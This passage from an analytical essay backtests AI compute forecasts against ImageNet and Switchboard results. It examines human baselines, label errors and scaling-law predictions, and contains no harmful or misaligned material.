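The result depends most on the estimate of the brain's compute. Carlsmith's range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude, which widens to more than seven in the neural-network anchor. At the bottom of the range, the anchor is almost exactly right. A miss of 3.4 orders of magnitude is therefore evidence that the central estimate was too high, but Cotra's distribution was wide enough to allow for it.

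The last row uses the network that passed the usual human score on ImageNet in 2015. It used a thousandth of CLIP's compute, so both figures rise by three orders of magnitude. The neural-network anchor's error grows from 3.4 orders of magnitude to 6.4, and the unadjusted lifetime anchor goes from one order of magnitude too low to two too high. Much of the argument is therefore about which network should count as the first to reach human level.

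### Objections to the test

A defender of Cotra can fairly reply that vision doesn't test the long-horizon anchors, so evidence from vision isn't enough to dismiss the whole method. But the short-horizon anchor was too high even with a horizon of a tenth of a second.

Cannell doubts that horizon length is a real quantity, and argues that if it were, researchers who study compute scaling would already be writing about it. Some evidence suggests that it is real. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, had fewer parameters than AlexNet but took almost five orders of magnitude more compute to train. A game of Go lasts a couple of hundred moves, so the longer wait for feedback could account for about two of those orders of magnitude. In experiments with a toy task made from handwritten digits, a longer horizon mainly changed the constant, not the exponent, in the formula relating compute to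 the best model size. Cotra's H works in roughly the same way, although the effect in the experiments wasn't simply proportional to the horizon.

Another objection is that classification is only part of vision. If CLIP is just a classifier, it should be compared with the forecasts for 0.3 to 10% of the visual cortex. The forecast for the whole visual cortex applies to a machine that can do everything the visual cortex does, and CLIP's success is no evidence of how much compute that would take. Even finding and outlining several objects in one picture can be much harder for a machine than labelling it. Carlsmith gives the example of EfficientDet-D7, an efficient object detector that uses 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. Comparing CLIP with Cotra's forecast for the whole visual cortex overstates the forecast's error by several orders of magnitude.

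Cannell's own model is harder to test, because Cannell both chose and ranked the examples. Cannell says the choice was semi-random, based on rough importance, and made well before any calculation. But the ranking relies on judgement, and one judgement soon proved wrong. Cannell had written that VPT, an OpenAI network trained largely on videos of people playing Minecraft, played as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, who helped organise a Minecraft competition for AI systems, called this "wildly false".

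Cannell looked into it, agreed, and changed the claim to say VPT could craft diamond tools. The original claim had also contradicted Cannell's model, since VPT's training compute of 5 × 10²² FLOP was 1/200 of Cannell's figure for a human brain. Cannell still placed VPT between a cat and a raven. Shah put it well below a cat, suspecting that it had memorised the most common human strategies and wasn't especially good at planning.

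One commenter thought Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell, without looking up its training compute, ranked it closer to a raven. Lizards and ravens are more than three orders of magnitude apart in Cannell's table, about as far as the neural-network anchor was from CLIP.

Cannell answers that the model only needs to predict a correlation, and that even a weak one is substantial evidence given how simple the model is and how many systems there are to compare. This argument would be more convincing if people who didn't know the compute figures had done the ranking. Cannell imagined a committee of experts doing this, but nobody has convened one.

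## Image classification on ImageNet

In the last section, replacing CLIP with ResNet-152 as the first human-level network changed the forecast errors by three orders of magnitude. The claim that ResNet-152 reached human level depends on one benchmark, ImageNet, and on a human score from one person.

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowdworkers sorted into over 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). From 2010 to 2017, teams competed every year on a subset with 1,000 categories. They all trained on the same set of about 1.2 million pictures, and the organisers scored them on the same test set.

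Each picture has one official label. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which a network's top prediction differs from that label. Top-5 error is the share for which none of its top five predictions matches. The competition used top-5 error because many photographs show several things, and a network that outputs "desk" for a picture labelled "laptop" may still be right. NoisyStudent, a leading network of 2019, had a top-1 error of 11.6% but a top-5 error of 1.3%.

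### Where the human figure comes from

The usual human score, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the competition's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. Their annotators used a web page, written by Andrej Karpathy, that showed a test picture beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. For each test picture, the annotator picked five categories.

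Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they didn't know which categories existed. The organisers therefore relied on two annotators who practised first:

- A1 practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 and had an error of 5.1%.
- A2 practised on 100 pictures, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of A2's mistakes came from overlooking the right category on the list.

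"Human level" on ImageNet means the error rate of one annotator, A1. It was measured on 1,500 pictures, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same pictures, and the organisers judged A1's lead statistically significant.

A1 and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of A1's mistakes came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and another quarter from not knowing that a category existed. Only 7% of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved similar animals, but about a fifth involved small or thin objects, which caused none of A1's. A1's 5.1% error rate therefore depends on knowledge of dogs and of the category list as well as eyesight.

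The organisers also looked at 204 pictures that both annotators had labelled. Human error on these falls to 2.4% if a picture counts as correct when either annotator got it right. GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures was 4.9%, lower than its usual 6.7%, so these pictures were probably easier than average.

### From AlexNet to the networks of 2015

| Year | Network | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Features designed by hand | 28.2% |
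| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | PReLU-net | 4.94% |
| Late 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

All of these won the competition except PReLU-net, which Microsoft researchers published between competitions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported it as the first result to beat 5.1%, and cautioned that this did not mean machines had overtaken human vision in general. (The textbook gives the credit to ResNet, which came later in the year.)

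PReLU-net's error was 0.16 percentage points lower than A1's, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in A1's score. Achieving this lead required combining several networks, since the best single one had an error of 5.71%. ResNet's error of 3.57% was the first winning score below A1's uncertainty interval.

ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, roughly 20 times as much as AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷. Better methods also contributed to the progress between the two. He and colleagues let the network learn how strongly its units respond to negative inputs, which cut top-1 error from 33.8% to 32.6% in a 14-layer test network with almost no extra compute. They also found better starting values for the parameters, which let them train a 30-layer network that would not learn at all with the older values.

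Networks would have reached human level in 2013 if A2 had set the standard, or in 2017 if the combined score of 2.4% had.

### Five people with more practice

The claim that models passed human accuracy in 2015 looked less convincing after Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the human test in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). The five labellers, who all co-wrote the paper, practised on pictures outside the test and wrote a 400-page labelling guide. A dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped with the hardest dog breeds.

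Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring. Top-1 error penalises correct answers when a picture shows several things, and top-5 error can be too lenient. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a network that recognises a turtle can name all five and be marked correct. Shankar and colleagues allowed one guess and accepted any label that fitted the picture. To find those labels, three of them spent three months reviewing 182,597 predictions that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 pictures. They found more than one correct label for 18% of the ImageNet pictures.

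Each labeller then classified 2,000 pictures, taking a median of 26 seconds per picture. Half the pictures came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), closely following the original procedure, but networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 |
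|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Lowest-scoring labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Middle labeller | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Highest-scoring labeller | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five labellers outscored the networks of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points. FixRes, the best network in the test, roughly matched the median labeller on the original pictures but fell below every labeller on the new ones. The labellers' scores changed by less than a point between the two sets. On the 590 object categories, the best labeller got more than 99% right on both sets, while the best network got 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one.

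Three of the labellers had seen the test pictures during the review. Memory probably doesn't explain the result, because those three waited six months before training for the test, and the two who had never seen the pictures did as well as they did. But the labellers had all studied the categories for months, and an ordinary person would do much worse.

By this standard, networks reached human level around 2020 instead of 2015, and needed far more compute. FixRes has about 830 million parameters, and its training began with roughly a billion Instagram pictures. Training this family of networks usually takes about 1,100 FLOP per parameter per picture, so one pass through those pictures takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 90 times ResNet-152's total training compute.

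### Wrong and missing labels

The organisers had judged only about 5 of A1's 1,500 pictures to be mislabelled, or 0.3%. They looked for bad labels among the mistakes made by A1 and GoogLeNet, so they could miss one that happened to match any of the five guesses. Later reviews found many more:

- Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected five people's judgements on each proposed label for the 50,000 validation pictures, the set most researchers use to report top-1 error. For 3,163 pictures, no label survived.
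- *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that non-expert annotators, on average, could not tell the best networks' predictions from the official labels. It also found that networks get some of their accuracy from peculiarities of ImageNet that people don't notice.
- *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few leading networks, and found that nearly half were not mistakes at all.

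The most thorough review is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures, with suggestions from AI models. They sorted the pictures as follows:

| Official label | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the only valid label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Correct, but others are valid too | 15,279 | 30.6% |
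| Wrong, and another category fits | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| Wrong, and no category fits | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The official label is therefore wrong for about 12% of the pictures. If the new labels are right, a classifier that always gave a correct answer would match the official label at most 88% of the time. To reach 88%, it would have to guess correctly which answer the official labeller had chosen whenever several were valid.

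The best networks match the official label about 91% of the time, so they must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. They can learn to do this if the training labels contain similar mistakes. Some of the disagreements may be errors by Volkov and colleagues' annotators, who were not experts on animals. Even so, a top-1 error much below 12% is not clear evidence of better vision.

### A forecast from the amount of data

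Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, forecast what it would take to bring top-1 error down to 5%. They used a learning curve in which error falls as a power of the number of training pictures, m:

error ≈ 15.0 × m^(−0.309)

For ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the formula gives 19.4%, which the paper treats as the best score at the time. A second formula gives the network size that fits the data, with the number of parameters growing as m^0.57.

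Both formulas came from experiments in an earlier paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017). They trained ResNets of different depths and widths on portions of ImageNet, from one image per category to 800, and kept the best network for each portion. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Above that, error fell steadily as the number of images grew. In all the fields they tested, better designs shifted the error curve down without making it steeper.

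The 2019 forecast follows in five steps:

1. Error: 19.4% ÷ 5% = 3.88, so error must fall by a factor of 3.88.
2. Data: 3.88^(1/0.309) ≈ 81 times as many pictures, or about 103 million.
3. Model: 81^0.57 ≈ 12 times as many parameters, or 732 million.
4. Compute per picture: 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP for a batch of 32, or about 8.8 × 10¹¹ each.
5. Compute per pass: 1.03 × 10⁸ × 8.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The paper doesn't say how many passes the training would need. With AlexNet's 90, the total would be about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

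The 5% target is close to A1's score, but A1 had five guesses and the target allows only one. This matters because top-5 error fell faster than top-1 error as data grew in the 2017 experiments, with an exponent of −0.488. Halving top-5 error takes about four times as much data, compared with more than nine times for top-1 error.

Nobody seems to have labeled 103 million images with ImageNet's categories, so the exact forecast remains untested. The closest test is FixRes, which belongs to the same family of networks, has slightly more parameters than the forecast called for, and was trained on about ten times as many images. The formula predicts an error of about 2.5% for a billion images, but FixRes had a top-1 error of 13.6%.

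FixRes had an error of 4.5% under Shankar and colleagues' more generous scoring, which meets the 5% target. Counting one pass through the data, this took ten times the forecast compute. But that scoring also raised a typical network's accuracy by 8.9 points, which would lower the starting error from 19.4% to about 10.5%. With the same exponent, getting from there to 5% would take only 11 times as much data, and FixRes used about 770 times as much.

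The forecast was therefore too optimistic under either scoring method, though the Instagram pictures had users' hashtags instead of checked labels, so the network probably learned less from each one. The formula also has no minimum error. Hestness and colleagues had warned in 2017 that real learning curves must eventually flatten, and named mislabelled pictures as one likely cause.

### A forecast from the amount of compute

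Thompson and colleagues fitted error directly to compute, using published results instead of new experiments. Their revised 2022 version has two fits for ImageNet. For the computation in one pass through a network, they found

error ∝ compute^(−0.11)

The compute required rises as about the ninth power of performance, where performance is one divided by error, so halving the error takes about 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. The 95% interval for the power runs from 7 to 13.9, and compute explains 43% of the variation between networks. Statistical theory suggests the power could be as low as four, so Thompson and colleagues thought much more efficient methods were possible.

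For training they used the hardware method, without correcting for utilisation, and got a steeper power of about 14. Extrapolating it to lower errors gives the "polynomial" columns below. The "exponential" columns come from a different curve that fits the past about as well. (The paper gives compute in gigaflops, or billions of FLOP.)

| Top-1 error | Polynomial: FLOP | Polynomial: cost | Exponential: FLOP | Exponential: cost |
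|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5%, the best so far | 10²³ | $1 million | 10²³ | $1 million |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion | 10³⁶ | $10¹⁹ |
| 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | 10¹²⁹ | $10¹¹² |

Even on the curve that requires less compute, cutting error from 11.5% to 5% takes 100,000 times as much. Compute on that curve grows with the 14th power of the factor by which error falls, and (11.5 ÷ 5)¹⁴ is about 116,000. The better-known ninth power would give only 1,800. For the same 5% target, Hestness and colleagues' forecast was at least a million times lower than Thompson and colleagues', even allowing for 90 passes through the data.

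Thompson and colleagues projected these costs on the assumption that methods would not change. They meant the projections to show how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become, and did not expect anyone to pay the costs. A network that reached 5% error with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2030 would not by itself refute the projections.

### What later networks reached

NoisyStudent trained on about 1,000 chips for six days in 2019, which comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP at peak speed and agrees with the table's starting point after rounding. Google's CoAtNet-7 brought the error down to 9.1% in 2021, with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at peak speed. (The figure of 2 × 10²³ used for it earlier counts each core as a whole chip, although these chips have two.)

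In May 2022 another Google network, CoCa, reached an error rate of 9.0%, according to OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet*. Training took about five days on 2,048 chips, which would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP at peak speed. In 2026 CoCa was still first on the leaderboard in CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*.

Thompson and colleagues' curve can therefore be checked only from 11.5% to 9.0%. The last column below corrects for about two years of better algorithms, using their estimate that three years of algorithmic progress are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. Errors are in orders of magnitude.

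| Curve | Forecast for 9.0% error | Error against CoCa | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth power | 9 × 10²³ FLOP | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Fourteenth power | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Exponential | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | +2.4 | +1.7 |

Both powers fit well, given that the starting point is rounded to the nearest power of ten. Even after the correction, the exponential curve was about 50 times too high. CoCa also learned to caption pictures and match them with text, so a network built only for ImageNet might have needed less compute. All three curves may therefore be somewhat higher, relative to the compute needed, than the table shows.

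The drop from 11.5% to 9.0% covers only a short stretch of the curve, less than a third of the way to 5% on a log scale. The stall since 2022 doesn't confirm the rest of the forecast either, because nobody has tried with anywhere near 10²⁸ FLOP, and much of the remaining error comes from the labels.

### Why 5% is a poor target

With 12% of the official labels wrong, a network scored against them could reach a 5% error only by reproducing the wrong labels for at least 7% of the pictures, more than half of the mislabeled ones. Extra compute might help a network do that, but the result would not be a milestone in vision.

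Corrected labels don't settle the matter, because the answer depends on which correction a tester uses. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, one of the most accurate networks on ImageNet, and EfficientNet-L2, the design behind NoisyStudent. Their results imply these errors:

| Pictures and labels | EVA-02 | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Official labels, leaving out pictures that fit no category | 8.7% | 10.2% |
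| New labels, same pictures | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| New labels, only where the official label was valid | 3.2% | 4.2% |

EfficientNet-L2's error rate is already below 5% in the last row. On Thompson and colleagues' curve, which starts from a network of that design at 10²³ FLOP, reaching 5% takes 100,000 times as much compute. The pictures in the last row have undisputed labels and are probably easier to classify, which would lower both networks' error rates. Where the official label was wrong, EVA-02 gave a valid answer only about a third of the time.

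Error rates from careful reviewers differ by about as much as the target error rate. Shankar and colleagues scored FixRes at 4.5% error in 2020, while Volkov and colleagues scored EfficientNet-L2 at 9.5%, even though it does better than FixRes on the official labels.

Results from general-purpose models show how much a good ImageNet score depends on learning the dataset's labelling conventions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, had an error of 27.5% on the official labels and 22.4% on the new ones. Relabelling reduced its error by 5.1 percentage points, but EVA-02's by only 0.05. GPT-5.4 presumably took far more compute to train than EVA-02, yet a backtest using official top-1 error would rank it well behind a network from 2019.

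## Speech recognition

The human score on ImageNet came from one practised annotator. In speech recognition, Microsoft and IBM each measured a human score on the same recordings, less than six months apart. Their results differ enough to move the milestone's date by up to five years.

Both companies used the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

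The reference transcript is a careful written record of what the speaker said. If someone says "I was going to call her" and the recogniser outputs "I was going call her up", it has deleted one word and inserted another. Two errors in six words give a word error rate of 33%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters. It is usually lower, since writing "cot" for "cat" gets the whole word wrong but only one letter in three.

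### Two human scores for the same telephone calls

The recordings come from a test set that NIST, the US standards agency, released in 2000. Half of it, called Switchboard, is telephone conversations between strangers on a set topic. The other half, CallHome, is calls between friends and family, who speak more casually. Each half has about 21,000 words.

Machine error on Switchboard recordings fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). Researchers usually put human error at 4%, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues could trace that figure only to a "personal communication", so they measured human error themselves in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016).

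Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week. One week, Xiong and colleagues added the test set to the batch without comment. One person typed each recording from scratch, and a second person listened to it and corrected the transcript. Both heard the same short clips as the machine, from one side of the conversation at a time.

IBM's researchers thought the resulting figure of 5.9% looked high. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a much more careful test. Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, learned the conventions of the reference transcripts and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech. A senior transcriber then checked their work, and IBM reported the best of the three results.

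| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft concluded that its system had reached human parity. IBM concluded that no system had, and called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

Two of the Microsoft researchers explained the difference in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017). IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, listened many more times and could hear the whole conversation. This last advantage probably mattered most on CallHome, where it lets a listener get used to unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. The Microsoft transcribers also skipped a lot of small words. On CallHome they left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20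 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber. Picking the best transcriber made less difference, since the error rates of IBM's three checked transcripts average 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome.

Microsoft had measured what a paying customer would get, and IBM had measured something closer to what careful people can do. Stolcke and Droppo point out that still more effort, such as letting transcribers confer, would lower human error further. The date of parity therefore depends on how hard the people were trying:

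| Human standard | Error | First matched by | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, both halves | 5.9% and 11.3% | Microsoft | 2016 |
| IBM's best transcriber, Switchboard | 5.1% | Microsoft | 2017 |
| IBM's best transcriber, CallHome | 6.8% | IBM | 2021 |

*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2017 result, and *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports the 2021 result. IBM's 2021 system had an error of 4.3% on Switchboard, still slightly above the old figure of 4%.

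Microsoft's 2016 lead on Switchboard was a tenth of a percentage point, or about 21 words, and was not statistically significant. Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, which could make a machine look better than it is. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on the other four speakers. The machine's error rate was higher for them (7.5% instead of 5.9%), but so was the human transcribers' (7.7% instead of 6.0%). Those four were probably harder to understand, although four speakers are too few to settle the question.

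Some of the measured errors were mistakes in the reference transcripts. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022), a professional linguist corrected the Switchboard references, and the researchers removed some oddities in the scoring. These changes lowered the word error rate of IBM's 2021 system from 4.3% to 2.3%. Two paid human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% under the same rules. The linguist could consult human transcripts but not machine ones, which if anything favoured the human transcribers. However, IBM's system had the advantage of receiving recordings already cut into utterances.

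By 2021, a machine was clearly more accurate than ordinary professional transcribers on these telephone calls. Nobody has repeated IBM's more careful human test with the corrected reference transcripts.

### Noise, accents and meetings

A recogniser can match people on one kind of recording and do far worse on another. In Baidu's own tests in 2015, its Deep Speech 2 system made fewer errors than people on newspaper articles read aloud. On speech recorded in noisy places, its word error rate was about 22%, compared with 12% for people.

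Newer systems have reversed that result, at least for some kinds of noise. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe recordings with and without background noise, letting them pause and replay each one. In the word error rates below, the error on any one recording is capped at 100%, because Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, occasionally kept repeating a phrase, which could push the error above 2,000%.

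| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% |
| Whisper large v3 turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% |

wav2vec 2.0 made fewer errors than the participants in the quiet recordings but twice as many in noise. Whisper and Parakeet, an Nvidia recogniser, had trained on far more speech, much of it noisy. They also learn which words tend to follow each other, which helps them predict words that are unclear in the audio. The participants were not professional transcribers, so IBM's team might have done better.

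*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared how well people and speech recognisers identified New Jersey licence plate numbers, which can't be guessed from context, over degraded radio. People did significantly better than Google's recogniser in every condition. A recogniser based on Whisper did better than people when the radio signal dropped out in short bursts, with at least one of the audio encoding methods.

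People still transcribe some ordinary recordings more accurately than machines do. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares machine transcripts of American religious radio with human ones and finds an error of 5.14%. When a second person transcribed 100 of the clips, the two human versions differed by 2.57%.

Very short answers are much harder to transcribe. On one-word responses in *CARB* (2026), a test set with a range of accents, recognisers had error rates of 34% to 68%. Adding context cut errors by a few per cent overall, with the largest gains on one-word answers and on medium or heavy accents. But it also made the recognisers more likely to output the expected answer when the speaker gave a wrong one, which would be a serious fault in a program that marks pupils' answers.

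Meetings combine several problems for speech recognisers. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) lists noise, overlapping speech and distance from the microphone among the causes of worse performance. It reports error rates for the best systems of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. When OpenAI tested Whisper on recorded meetings in 2022, its error rate was about 17% with headset microphones and 36% with a single distant one. Without a human score for the same recordings, it's hard to say how much of that gap a human transcriber would close.

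### Moore's forecast of hours

Long before any of these systems, the British speech researcher Roger Moore tried to work out how much data a recogniser would need to match a person. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, took published error rates for recognisers of broadcast news, trained on anything from ten minutes to 140 hours of speech. Plotted against the logarithm of the hours, the errors fell roughly on straight lines:

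error ≈ a − b × log₁₀(hours)

In one series, b was about 4.3, so ten times as much speech reduced the error by 4.3 percentage points. Moore extended the lines until they approached zero error. The three lines based on a 2002 study did so at 600,000 to 800,000 hours, and the two based on a 2000 study at 3 to 10 million hours.

Moore also estimated that people hear about 1,000 hours of speech by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. A recogniser would therefore need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. Trained on a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours, it would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong.

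Zero is too strict a target, because people make mistakes too. Stopping the same lines at 5%, close to IBM's human figure for Switchboard, gives a much lower requirement:

| Series | Hours for 5% error | Hours for zero error |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, human transcripts | 70,000 | 800,000 |
| 2002, machine transcripts | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| 2000, machine transcripts, filtered | 220,000 | 3 million |
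| 2000, machine transcripts, unfiltered | 740,000 | 10 million |

The table leaves out the third 2002 series, which came from a recogniser trained on far less written text. The two 2002 rows use only the last three points of each series, which reproduce Moore's own figures for zero error. The choice of points greatly affects the result. A line through all five points of the human-transcribed series would reach 5% at only about 1,000 hours, but it fits badly because the improvement had already slowed. It gives 15.6% at 123 hours, where the measured error was 18.0%.

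The Microsoft and IBM systems trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech. In the 5% column, Moore's lines were too high by 1.5 to 2.6 orders of magnitude, even though researchers considered telephone conversations harder than broadcast news. By 2021, Tüske and colleagues had reached a Switchboard error of 5.0% with 300 hours of recordings, although their language model also learned from the transcripts of the other 1,700 hours. Compared with that result, the lines were too high by 2.4 to 3.4 orders of magnitude.

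But Moore was extrapolating the methods of 2003, and called the amount of speech they would need "fantastic". The paper concluded that more data alone would not be enough and that researchers needed methods that changed the slope of the line. This conclusion held up well. Switchboard error stayed at around 15% in the mid-2000s and fell well below 10% only after researchers switched to deep neural networks. The drop from Moore's figures to 2,000 hours in 2017 implies that the speech needed for 5% error fell by about 22% to 34% a year.

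The forecast looks better if the milestone is coping with noise. Parakeet, which made about a third as many errors as people in the noisy recordings, was trained on about 120,000 hours. That is inside the range for 5% error, though a smaller training set might have been enough. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours, about 440,000 of them English speech with English transcripts, and the third version of the large Whisper model on about 5 million hours. Moore associated these quantities with almost no errors, but Whisper still makes many.

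Hours of audio are also a poor measure on their own. The 2022 version of Whisper, which wasn't trained on Switchboard, had an error rate of about 14% on it, more than twice that of systems trained on 2,000 hours of similar calls. A child has heard about 2,000 hours of speech by the age of three, but without transcripts.

### What the systems cost to train

Backtesting on compute is harder than backtesting on hours because so few speech papers report their computation. Thompson and colleagues had to drop Switchboard from their study for this reason. The parity papers report some of the inputs, but each omits something required for a backtest.

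IBM's 2017 paper comes closest to a full account. Its largest acoustic network, the part that maps sound to speech units, trained for 80 days on two Nvidia K80 cards. Each card has a peak speed of about 8.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the cards ran at a third of that speed, the total is

2 × 8.7 × 10¹² × 80 × 86,400 × 0.33 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Counting operations from the network's description gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁹, so the estimate is probably sound. Two smaller acoustic networks add about 2 × 10¹⁸ each. The five neural language models together add a similar amount for each pass through their training text, but Saon and colleagues don't give the number of passes.

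Microsoft's 2016 paper gives training time as a multiple of the length of the speech. Its slowest network took 1,200 hours on one graphics card to make one pass through 2,000 hours of speech, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP assuming a third of peak speed. The number of passes is again missing. With several passes and several other networks, the whole system probably used around 10²⁰ FLOP. Much of this compute was used for a small improvement. The best single acoustic network listed with the full language models had an error rate of 6.6%, and combining all the networks lowered this to 5.8%.

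For the 2022 version of Whisper, OpenAI published the size of the model and the length of training. The model has 1.55 billion parameters and divides each 30-second clip into 1,500 steps, and it trained on about 6.7 × 10⁸ clips, counting repeats:

6 × 1.55 × 10⁹ × 1,500 × 6.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 9 × 10²¹ FLOP

This estimate is probably somewhat too high because the half of the model that generates the text takes fewer steps per clip. A reasonable range is 5 to 9 × 10²¹.

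| System | Hours of speech | Training compute, FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2, 2015 | 12,000 | 2 to 3 × 10¹⁹ | Beat people on read news, lost in noise |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 2,000 | About 10²⁰ | 5.8% on Switchboard |
| IBM, 2017 | 1,975 | 4 to 6 × 10¹⁹ | 5.5% on Switchboard |
| Whisper, 2022 | 680,000 | 5 to 9 × 10²¹ | 14% on Switchboard, without training on it |

The results in the last column come from different tests, so the table can't show how error falls with compute. It does give a rough upper bound of about 10²⁰ FLOP for matching ordinary professional transcribers on Switchboard with the methods of 2016 and 2017. A forecast of 10²² FLOP for that milestone would have been too high by at least two orders of magnitude. A forecast of 10¹⁸ FLOP might have been too low, but this can't be checked because nobody published a series of smaller attempts that failed.

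### A forecast from a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues applied the method they used for ImageNet to speech as well. They started from a recogniser with a character error rate of 9.5% and asked what it would take to reach 4%. Their learning curve, with m as the number of characters in the training transcripts, is

error ≈ 30.5 × m^(−0.291)

They projected that the recogniser would need 33 times as much data (14 billion characters) and a model 6.6 times larger (727 million parameters). One training step would take 7.2 × 10¹³ FLOP and 5.8 seconds on their assumed chip. A pass through the data would take 93 days, which works out at about 1.4 million steps and 10²⁰ FLOP.

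The factor of 33 doesn't follow from the printed formula. Cutting the error from 9.5% to 4% is a reduction by a factor of 2.375, which requires about 2.375^(1/0.291) ≈ 19 times the data. With 33 times the data, the formula gives an error of 3.4%. Using 19 would also shrink the model and reduce the compute per pass to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Either the formula or the target may have lost precision in print, but the difference is small for a compute forecast.

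A bigger problem is the target of 4% character error, for which the paper cites Microsoft's 2017 system. That system's headline result is a *word* error rate of 5.1%. Since character error is usually lower than word error, a recogniser with 4% character error could easily get more than 5.1% of words wrong. Microsoft's system had also trained on only 2,000 hours of speech. Hestness and colleagues started from 1,674 gigabytes of audio, which would be about 14,500 hours in the usual format for speech. Their projection therefore amounts to about 480,000 hours to reach a target taken from a system trained on 2,000. Both figures can be right, because the curve describes one design trained on one set of recordings, presumably more varied than Switchboard. For the same reason, the curve can't be read as the requirement for human-level speech recognition in general.

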